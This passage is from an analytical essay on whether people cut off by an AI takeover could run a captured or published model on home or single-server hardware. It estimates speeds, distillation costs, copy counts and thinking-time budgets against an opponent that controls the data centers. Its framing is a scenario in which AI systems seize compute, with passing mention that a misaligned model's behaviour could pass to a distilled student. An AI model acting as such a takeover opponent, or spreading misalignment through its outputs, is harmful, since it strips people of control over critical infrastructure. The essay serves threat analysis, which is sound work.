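| 768 GB computer, two RTX 5090s | K3, 2 bits | 4 | 3 days | 50–70 |
| 16 GB10s, after 64,000 tokens | K3, original | 8.8 | 32 hours | 761 |
| Four Mac Studios, 2 TB | K3, 817 GB | 14.7 | 19 hours | 238 |
| 16 GB10s, short text | K3, original | 15 | 19 hours | – |
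| 80 RTX 5090s | K3, original | 20 | 14 hours | – |
| Four Mac Studios, 1.5 TB | K2 Thinking | 28.3 | 10 hours | – |
| 16 data-center GPUs | K3, original | 118 | 2.4 hours | – |

A laptop running for ten hours overnight at 0.6 tokens per second writes about 21,600 tokens, enough for one hard problem. That might be acceptable for a short question about a disease or a damaged generator. It would not work for a programming agent, which reads files and error messages between steps. The laptop takes most of a working day to read a 10,000-token file, while the GB10 cluster takes 13 seconds and the Mac cluster 42.

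In Ziskind's test, K3 took about four hours to build a web application with a coding agent on the Mac cluster. A cloud service finished the same job in about 15 minutes, but it used other models, so the comparison doesn't measure speed alone. At 14.7 tokens per second, the Macs could have generated at most about 210,000 tokens in four hours, so a million tokens would cover perhaps five such jobs.

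The builder of the GB10 cluster concluded that K3 was too slow for programming with an agent, at least for now, because its speed drops quickly as the text gets longer. Another user in the thread disagreed, since K3 can work unsupervised for many hours and nobody has to wait. The holders would probably agree with the second user, because the builder was comparing his cluster with cloud services he could use instead, and the holders would not have that option.

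### Pooling computers over the internet

Few people own 16 GB10s, but 16 households might own one each. Suppose they split K3, with about six consecutive layers in each home. Each machine would hold about 98 GB of the original file, which fits. To generate a token, the first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on down the chain. The last machine picks the token and sends it back to the first, which can then start on the next one.

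Each result is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, so the amount of data is no problem. The time per token, assuming a delay of 40 milliseconds between homes and an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, is roughly:

| Step | Time per token |
|---|---|
| Delay on 16 links | 0.64 seconds |
| Sending 14 kilobytes over 15 of them | 0.09 seconds |
| Reading 137 GB of weights, one machine after another | 0.50 seconds |
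| Total | 1.23 seconds |

The households would get about 0.8 tokens per second, slightly more than one laptop running WASTE. But they would run the model at its original precision and could process prompts much faster. A connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second can carry about 170 prompt tokens per second, and the machines can work on different parts of the prompt at the same time.

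Faster internet connections would not help much, because more than half of the time is delay, which depends mainly on distance and the equipment along the way. Dividing every layer among all the homes, as the cluster in one room can do, would be far slower, because 186 exchanges of 40 milliseconds each would take more than 7 seconds per token in delays alone.

Speculative decoding helps somewhat, since several guessed tokens can pass between the households together. With eight tokens per pass, the households would send more data and read more experts, so each pass would take about 2.4 seconds. If the guesses were correct as often as those of vLLM's draft model, the households would generate between 1.1 and 1.9 tokens per second.

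The chain can produce many more tokens in total when it handles many conversations at once. Each machine works for only about 31 milliseconds per token and then waits more than a second for its next turn, during which it could process tokens from other conversations. About 40 conversations could run at once, each at 0.8 tokens per second, for a total of roughly 32 tokens per second.

Petals, a volunteer network that started in 2022, split BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, across volunteers' graphics cards in the same way. The Petals developers reported about one token per second. BLOOM is far smaller than K3, but this speed is close to the estimate for the 16 households, partly because BLOOM uses all its weights for every token.

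A chain also stops when any of its machines does. If each of the 16 households is online 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 16 are online at once only 72 percent of the time. The group could store every block of layers in two homes, but it would then need 32 machines. When a machine fails, its part of the KV cache is also lost, and its replacement has to recompute it before the conversation can continue.

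The internet may be the weakest point for the holders of a captured model. Systems that control large data centers could perhaps watch or block the traffic, and the internet shutdown that Vermeer considers would cut off the holders too. People in one building could avoid both problems by connecting their machines by cable.

### Why training is harder to pool

Training across homes would require far more communication. Uploading one full set of A.X K2's gradients, about 2.8 TB, would take 13 days at 20 megabits per second. The training run had at least 120,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take over 4,000 years if each step required one.

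Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train separately for several hundred steps before the sites average their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, A.X K2 would need about 240 exchanges. At 20 megabits per second, the exchanges would still take eight and a half years, but a site with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could finish them in about two months. Compressing the updates would shorten this further. Training might need more steps to reach the same quality, because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

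However, in this method each site needs the full training memory, at least 8.3 TB for A.X K2, which no home has. Sites can split a model by layers for training too, but then they have to send intermediate results for every token in both directions. A step of A.X K2's run covered about 64 million tokens, so at 14 kilobytes per token, each link would carry over 900 GB per step for the forward pass alone.

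Pooled training has therefore relied on much smaller models and on better hardware than most people own. In 2024, for example, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using data-center GPUs in several countries. By the 6ND formula, this took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one twenty-seventh of A.X K2's pre-training. Larger runs have followed, but each site still needs strong hardware.

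Fine-tuning with LoRA would be more realistic for the holders, since they would only exchange updates to the small set of weights it adds. If those weights came to 0.1 percent of A.X K2's size, a full set of their gradients would be about 2.8 GB, which a 20-megabit connection can upload in under 20 minutes. Each site would still need about 1.1 TB of memory by Spheron's rule of thumb.

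## Could a smaller model on a home computer do the same work?

Running Kimi K3 at home is either very slow or requires tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment. A model with about 32 billion parameters fits on a single gaming graphics card at 4 bits per weight. Generating each token requires reading about 17 GB from memory, so an RTX 5090 could generate up to about 100 tokens per second. A laptop running K3 generates 0.6. Several good models of about 32 billion parameters are free to download. If one of them could do the holders' work, they would need neither a captured model nor a server.

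### How far gaming-card models trail the frontier

Epoch AI studied this in August 2025. It first calculated the largest model that fits entirely in a card's memory:

memory = weights + KV cache + software overhead.

An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 GB (29.8 GiB) of memory. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for software, and assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, which is typical of 4-bit files. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters, compared with 28 billion on the older RTX 4090.

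Epoch AI then compared the best open models below these limits with the best models of any size. For each of four measures, it fitted one trend line to the top scores of the small models and another to those of the frontier models, and calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
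| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

The 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The four measures also overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index then included the first two tests. 8,000 tokens is short for a model that reasons at length. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens need a 15 GiB cache, which by the same formula leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

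### Newer small models

Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the study, as its publication list, *Open-weight models*, shows no newer edition through October 2026. But scores from other sources suggest the lag has not grown. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning in April, eight months after GPT-5's release, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched it at low reasoning. Neither setting was GPT-5's best, so the lag behind GPT-5 at full effort was probably longer.

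By August 2026 the next small Qwen model had come much closer to the large ones. It scored one point below GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In a June comparison, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model then 3.4 months old (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). That would put the small Qwen model roughly five months behind the closed frontier, but the two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, because the June comparison gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and Willison's implies 53.

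A combined score can hide large differences between abilities. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks, which take many steps, while GPT-5 at medium scored 46. But both small models did far worse than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also penalises invented answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models cannot close this gap by reasoning for longer.

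The holders could make up some of the difference with an offline encyclopedia and technical manuals, if they had saved copies that the model could search. The model would still have to search for the right things, and it might output something false without searching.

Long tasks may also cause trouble for the smallest models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that extensive training on long tasks made the small models prone to repetitive loops. The developers added a further training stage to the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models to correct this.

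### Distilling a captured model

Holders with a captured model and one server could also use the large model to improve a small one through distillation. The large model (the teacher) answers many prompts, writing out its reasoning. The holders discard answers they can show to be wrong, then fine-tune an existing small model (the student) to predict the teacher's text token by token.

In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA:

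| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within a few points of R1 in mathematics but scored more than nine points below it on GPQA. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on GPQA, so the smallest student kept little of R1's ability in science.

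Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. If the captured model were as large as K3 and the holders had the smallest server that runs it, with eight B300s, generating that much text would take almost 14 months at 111 tokens per second, writing one answer at a time. If the server instead batched 16 conversations and the router spread its choices evenly, each step would read about 480 GB of weights instead of 137. A step would then take about 14 milliseconds instead of about 9, assuming that the other delays stayed the same. Each step would produce 16 tokens, so the server would generate about 1,100 tokens per second and finish in about six weeks.

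Training the student would be quicker. One pass over the text with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At the speed per chip that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K2, eight chips would finish in about two days. At 12 bytes per weight, the data structures needed for training would take up 384 GB, not counting activations, and would fit easily in the server's 2.3 TB. Generating the text takes about as much arithmetic as training on it but uses the chips far less efficiently.

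So one server could do both jobs, one after the other. Home equipment would struggle with the first job, generating the text. Four Mac Studios producing 14.7 tokens per second would need more than eight years to do it.

The estimate assumes that the holders already have a good small model. *K2-Horizon* describes a 32-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that pre-training took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same server about 32 years.

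The 2025 recipe might also do little for a newer student. It gave Qwen2.5 a way of reasoning that it largely lacked, but Qwen 3.8 27B has presumably had much more training of this kind already. Current developers use far more text. *K2-Horizon*'s 7-billion-parameter model, for example, was fine-tuned on 250 billion tokens. The teacher would need about seven years to write that much on the server.

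The holders would do better to train the smaller model only in the abilities they need, where Epoch AI expects much larger savings. For instance, they could have the teacher write only about the kind of network they need to defend. Having the weights would also give them an advantage over companies that distill a rival's model through its public service, because they could record the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities give the student more information than the chosen token alone. This works best if both models divide text into the same tokens.

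Even with good distillation, the essay's author, Anson Ho, would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad set of abilities. A 32-billion-parameter student is almost ninety times smaller than K3 by total parameters, but only about three times smaller by active parameters. Ho also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well as imitation. If the captured model is misaligned, its student might learn the same misaligned behaviour from its text.

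### What happens to the lag when training stops

In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI infers that new frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. It attributes this trend to open developers' growing training runs, techniques such as distillation, and better graphics cards. People cut off from the data centers after a takeover could not count on the trend continuing, because open developers would have no data centers either, nobody outside could query the newest closed models for training text, and new cards might not arrive.

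The holders' models would then stay as they were, whether published or captured. If the systems in the data centers kept improving at the old pace, the best model that runs on a gaming card would start 6 to 12 months behind them and be 18 to 24 months behind a year later. A captured model that had been the best in the world would by then be a year behind. If AI systems sped up AI research, both would fall behind faster.

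Some kinds of progress would still help a fixed set of weights, because they change how the holders store or run the model:

| Kind of progress | Example | Helps a fixed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Better compression | Giving more bits to sensitive experts | Yes |
| Better software | K3 on a laptop, from 0.33 to about 0.6 tokens per second | Yes |
| Add-ons that guess tokens ahead | *K2-Horizon*'s adapters, up to 2.2 times faster | Yes, after a little training |
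| Better model designs | *K2-Horizon*'s 36-billion-parameter model, which nearly matches a 32-billion one with a seventh of the active parameters | No |
| Better training data and methods | About six times less compute each year for the same ability | No |

The first three make a model cheaper or faster to run. They cannot give it knowledge or skills that its weights lack, and hardware still limits the speed. The adapters in *K2-Horizon* propose several tokens at once without a separate draft model and leave output quality unchanged, but someone has to train a new adapter for each model.

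Published rates of progress usually combine these gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes this to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. Much of the decline comes from new models replacing old ones, and cheaper commercial services would not help a group that has only a captured model and a single server to run it on.

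The sixfold yearly gain in the last row of the table is Epoch AI's estimate. In principle, the holders could benefit from it by training a new model. If methods kept improving at that rate, the 32-year run would take about five years with methods from a year later, and under a year with methods from two years later. But developers find better methods through experiments, which take most of the compute at AI companies. The holders would have almost no compute to spare, so they would probably have to work with the methods they knew when they lost the data centers.

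### A published model or a captured one

The holders may not need to capture a model, because K3 and other large models are already public. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. It took the leading open model on each day from January to late May and found the last date when no closed model was significantly better. The lag rose to six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average gap on Epoch AI's combined scale of ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

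Four months is probably too low an estimate of the lag on real work. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and that companies do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of the longer lag on private tests could come from outside companies running the open models badly. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a longer lag, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

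A lag of less than a year still leaves the holders with very capable models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful. Hobbyists have also already compressed published models and written software to run them, while a captured model might have an unfamiliar design. A published model from another developer may also be less likely to share the aims of the systems in the data centers, although nobody could be sure of that.

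The case for capture depends on tasks that only the newest models can do. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Attacking and defending computer systems is probably the most important example, since the holders' opponent runs on computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in this field. The British institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as a closed model four months older on narrow tasks, but only matched one seven months older on long exercises.

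Open models are still useful for this work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks might be enough against ordinary, poorly maintained machines. They would be much less likely to work against an opponent whose own models were six months or more ahead at finding and fixing the same security holes. A captured frontier model would, at best, start out as capable as that opponent's models.

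For medical questions, repairs and ordinary programming, a published model is therefore probably good enough, and capturing a model would add little. Capture would be worth the risk mainly for computer security and long unsupervised projects, and only if the holders had the hardware to run the model and people who could check its work. Published models would be available only if someone had saved the files before the takeover. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model is about 15 GB and fits on a cheap USB stick, so copies of it are likely to survive in more places than copies of K3, which is 1.56 TB.

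## How many copies, and how much thinking time, would be needed to matter?

The holders of a captured frontier model might use it for computer security or a long project, but the data centers would be running the same model, or a better one, on far more chips. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems could win such a conflict through numbers alone, even if they were no cleverer than people. Whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is over a thousand times the number of people Intel or Google employs, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

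Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses smaller numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027.

### Copies per training run

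Karnofsky gets his figure by dividing the compute used for training, which he assumes is 10³⁰ FLOP, by the 10¹⁴ FLOP per second he assumes one copy needs. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for about one year. He took both numbers from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them for a system arriving around 2036, so they do not describe any existing model.

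Figures from real models can replace them. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs about 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If a copy writes 50 tokens per second all year, then

one copy-year: 2.08 × 10¹¹ × 50 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

copy-years per training run: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.5 million.

This is about 200 times lower than Karnofsky's result. The training run is 2,000 times smaller than the one he assumed, but each copy of K3 needs only a tenth of the arithmetic he allowed.

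The calculation combines one company's training run with another company's model, and the two are a poor match. Using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model with K3's active parameters would require training it on about 800 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as A.X K2 was trained on. A model with that much training compute probably has more active parameters, so each copy would need more computing power to run. With five times as many active parameters, the result would be 300,000 copy-years. For A.X K2, whose training and running compute are both public, the same method gives about 15,600 copy-years.

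Hardware also falls far short of its peak speed in practice. Eight chips, each with the B200's 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could in theory run almost 3,500 copies of K3 at 50 tokens per second each. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of NVIDIA hardware, tested K3 on one server with eight B300s, which belong to the same generation, and its results imply about 11 copies. The chips were using roughly 0.3 percent of their peak arithmetic speed.

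### Batching

A server stores the weights once, no matter how many conversations it runs. Here, a "copy" means one conversation running at a given speed, so a single server can run many copies.

For one conversation, K3 reads about 137 GB of weights to write one token. If 64 conversations run together and the router spreads its choices evenly, they use about 610 of the 896 experts in each layer, so the server reads around 1,100 GB per step. It reads eight times as much but writes 64 tokens instead of one. Openzeka's measurements, without speculative decoding, show the effect:

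| Conversations at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 |
| 32 | 35 | 1,126 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 |

As the number of conversations increased from 1 to 64, the average time between tokens rose from 9.5 to 30.8 milliseconds. The extra reading accounts for about 15 of the additional 21 milliseconds, so the estimate above is roughly right. The total output speed for 16 conversations is lower than the 1,100 tokens per second estimated earlier for distilling a captured model, so writing the training text would take eight or nine weeks instead of six.

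With 256 conversations, nearly every expert would be in use, and the server would read only 40 percent more per step than with 64. It might then generate about 5,000 tokens per second in total, if it had enough memory for all the conversations.

The eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory in total, and the weights take up at least 1,561 GB. If the software and duplicated weights leave 60 GB per chip for the KV cache, and each chip stores 30 kilobytes per token (about what Hyperstack's H100s needed), the server has room for 2 million tokens. That is enough for 200 conversations of 10,000 tokens, 20 of 100,000, or 2 of a million.

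Long prompts also slow the model down. Openzeka's prompts and answers were only 128 tokens each. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, tested K3 on 16 B200s with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 2,048. With 32 requests at once, the chips produced 298 tokens per second in total, or 9.3 for each request. Lambda used twice as many chips as Openzeka and got about a quarter of the output. Programming agents read long files, so their workload would resemble Lambda's test more than Openzeka's.

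The holders would have to choose between many slow conversations and a few fast ones. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Amodei's upper figures for the number of copies and their speed are therefore hard to reach together on the same chips.

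Speculative decoding suits running a single conversation quickly. In Openzeka's test, it raised the speed of one conversation from 101 to 188 tokens per second, made no difference with 16 simultaneous conversations, and more than halved the speed with 64. Holders with one urgent problem could also use software built for a single user. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, which turns the whole model into one continuously running program, ran GLM-5 at up to 494 tokens per second on eight B200s. But TileRT supports very few models, and adding each new model design takes a lot of engineering work.

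A laptop gains little from batching, because each added conversation mostly uses different experts, which must be read from the disk. A laptop running at 0.6 tokens per second produces about one eightieth as much text as a copy running at 50 tokens per second.

### The same count for the opponent

A training run of Grok 4's size would use between 50,000 and 160,000 B200s for 70 days, as estimated earlier. After training, those chips could all run copies of the model. The table compares them with one eight-chip server, assuming output grows in proportion to the number of chips.

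| Basis | Copies on one server | Copies on 50,000 to 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| K3 at 50 tokens per second, theoretical peak | 3,500 | 22 to 69 million |
| K3 at about 50, from Openzeka's test | 11 | 69,000 to 220,000 |
| K3 at 27, from Openzeka's test | 64 | 400,000 to 1.3 million |
| Kimi K2.6 at 50, from SemiAnalysis | about 60 | 380,000 to 1.2 million |

The last row comes from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, which lists 3,449 tokens per second per B200. The test used about eight prompt tokens for every output token, so only about a ninth of that figure is output. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives 6,083 tokens per second per chip for K3, but that figure includes input, much of which the server had probably already processed and stored, so it can't be converted into a number of copies.

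One training cluster from mid-2025 could run between tens of thousands and about a million copies. Amodei was writing about the clusters of 2027, which will be several times larger if training compute keeps growing as it has. His figure of "millions" is therefore reasonable for slow copies of an efficient model. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions would need far more hardware than one such cluster.

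The opponent's advantage is easier to estimate than its number of copies. Whichever row of the table is right, this one cluster would give the opponent the equivalent of 6,000 to 20,000 of the holders' servers. Its advantage would be somewhat greater in practice, because larger installations batch requests more efficiently.

### What extra thinking time buys

A model can often answer a question better if it uses more compute on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this extra compute improves only the current answer, whereas training improves every answer, but users can direct it to the hardest or most valuable questions. This suits people who have a captured model, one server and few questions.

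*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes three ways to use the extra compute. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, it can revise its answer repeatedly, or it can make many separate attempts from which a vote or a check picks one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

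1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is 47 percent. One B300 server could run all 64 at once and, at 20,000 tokens each, finish in about 12 minutes. In practice the attempts are not independent, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The holders would still have to recognise the right answer among the 64, which is easy only for work they can test, such as programs. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model in which a scoring system picks the best of several answers. In this model, extra attempts help more than extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

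Checking a weak model's reasoning can help it solve many more problems. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 43.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems when it answered directly. It solved 65.4 percent when software had it try several lines of reasoning and used another model to score them.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 how much training such methods could replace, for models of about GPT-4's generation:

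| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or unusual skills | 10 to 100 times | a factor of about 10 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | a factor of about 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

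A factor of 100 in training compute is about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The last row is based on programming problems and formal mathematics, and the two researchers have little confidence in it because they extrapolated well beyond their data. They name hacking and chip design as practical tasks that might also belong in that row. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts replace only about a factor of 10 in training compute, and further attempts don't help. Current models such as K3 reason at length by default, so they have probably already used up part of these gains.

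One server could handle the increases in the first two rows. If a question normally takes 20,000 tokens, a thousandfold increase brings it to 20 million. Openzeka's server, running 64 conversations at once, would generate that many in a little over three hours, so the holders could ask about seven such questions a day. With a millionfold increase, one question would take the server more than four months.

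The opponent could use all the same methods, and it could train new models as well. Epoch AI has modelled how the two kinds of compute combine. Let f(T, I) be the output of an AI system with training compute T and inference compute I. The model makes two assumptions:

- Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
- A developer can divide training compute by x and keep the same output by multiplying inference compute by xᶜ, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ).

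Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ, so output is proportional to

I × Tᶜ.

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a developer that doubles both its training and running compute gets four times the output, while holders who cannot train would only double their output by doubling their chips. If both sides began with the same weights and the opponent later doubled both kinds of compute, its lead would grow from 6,000 times to 24,000 times.

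Both assumptions hold only up to a point. Epoch AI notes that the exchange usually works over only a few factors of ten, and no number of copies of a very weak model would equal a strong one. Extra copies can also duplicate each other's work, so the formula is unreliable when thousands of them work on one problem.

### A measured case in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a test that shows what it costs to run AI models on hard problems. The test has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved at the time. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and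 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any of the problems. It solved one for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. This brought the total to five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000:

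| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Astra could solve two of the problems every time and a few others some of the time, but it never solved most of them, however often Epoch AI tried. Epoch AI had also accidentally given Astra a larger budget in the original run, because it had no price list for Astra yet and metered it at about half its real price. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the extra money led to only one more solution, which Epoch AI did not count in the score.

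The additional attempts also overlapped. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the 12 solutions to problems 1, 74 and 126 contained only seven distinct arguments.

At the $71.92 per hour that Runpod charged for eight B300s, $300 pays for about four hours of server time, $10,000 for almost six days and $220,000 for four months. Token prices give a similar estimate for K3. At the $15 per million output tokens that GMI Cloud lists, $300 buys 20 million tokens, which Openzeka's server could generate in a little over three hours at full load. These estimates are rough, because a captured Astra might need more hardware than K3 and OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit, but one server could probably have repeated the whole experiment in months.

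In a case like this, a better model would help the holders more than a bigger budget. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which rank above K3 on general tests, solved none of the 68 problems, so K3 would probably have failed too. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of them as solved, many in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. People with a model captured in August would not have had whatever improvement made those solutions possible.

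### If good answers are expensive

Karnofsky's calculation assumes that a copy running at its normal rate does about as much work as a person. This may not hold if the model has to reason at length to do the work. If an expert's work takes a thousand times as much compute as he allowed, his 300 million workers become 300,000, and the argument from numbers looks much weaker.

This would hurt the holders more than their opponent. If a day of expert work takes 1,000 copies of K3 running for a day, the cluster in the table above, with 69,000 to 220,000 copies at 50 tokens per second, would do the work of 69 to 220 experts. One server with 11 copies would need three months to do one day of expert work. The ratio between the two sides stays the same, but the opponent can still staff several projects while the holders can barely finish one task. The opponent can also put more thinking time into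 a single question by directing thousands of copies at it.

If AI reasoning took a lot of computing power, human experts would be harder to replace, which would help people in general. A group with good engineers and doctors might then get more from them than from the model on its server.

### One answer or constant work

The holders would do best with tasks that need only one good answer. The table estimates how long such tasks would take on one server with eight B300s, using Openzeka's speeds for the first two rows and Runpod's price for the others.

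| Task | Assumed compute | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on an illness or a repair | 20,000 tokens | 3 minutes |
| A design that the holders can test | 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens | 12 minutes |
| An attack based on a published Firefox fix | $1,000 | 14 hours |
| An important open problem in mathematics, if the model can solve it | $10,000 | 6 days |
| A research programme with 10,000 hard subproblems | $300 each | almost 5 years |

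The opponent's advantage on a single question is much smaller than its advantage in servers, because adding chips hardly speeds up a single conversation. Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours of working time. An opponent with 6,000 servers could have run all of Epoch AI's attempts at once, but would still have waited hours for the first solution. It could also make more attempts, which would give it a better chance of solving a problem at the edge of the model's ability.

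Finding a flaw in the opponent's computers looks like another such task, because an attacker needs only one way in and can tell whether an attack works. But the opponent could search its own systems first, with the same model and thousands of times the compute. The holders' best chance would be to attack a machine that the opponent had not checked or could not repair.

A few copies could matter more if they gained control of more hardware. Karnofsky argues that even a single AI might hack into servers, recruit human allies and earn money to rent more computers, until it had a huge number of copies. In his scenario, humans still own the data centers and do not know what is happening. People holding a captured model would instead face an opponent that already controlled the largest stock of chips and had good reason to expect such an attempt.

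Constant defence requires much more capacity. At the speed Lambda measured, 16 B200s read about 100 million prompt tokens per day. If each computer in a network records 2,000 events a day, at 50 tokens each, the 16 chips could read the events from 1,000 computers but would have no capacity left for investigating them. Ordinary software could filter out most of the events first, but an attacker with the same model could learn which ones the filter ignores. The attacker can also try thousands of approaches at once, and the defenders have to react to every attempt, at any hour.

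Large-scale research is the least promising use. The programme in the last row of the table would take the holders almost five years, and by then its early results might be out of date. With 6,000 servers, the opponent could do the same amount of computing in about seven hours, although the slowest subproblems could take several days. The opponent could also use the results to train a better model.

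## Would chips, electricity and spare parts still be available?

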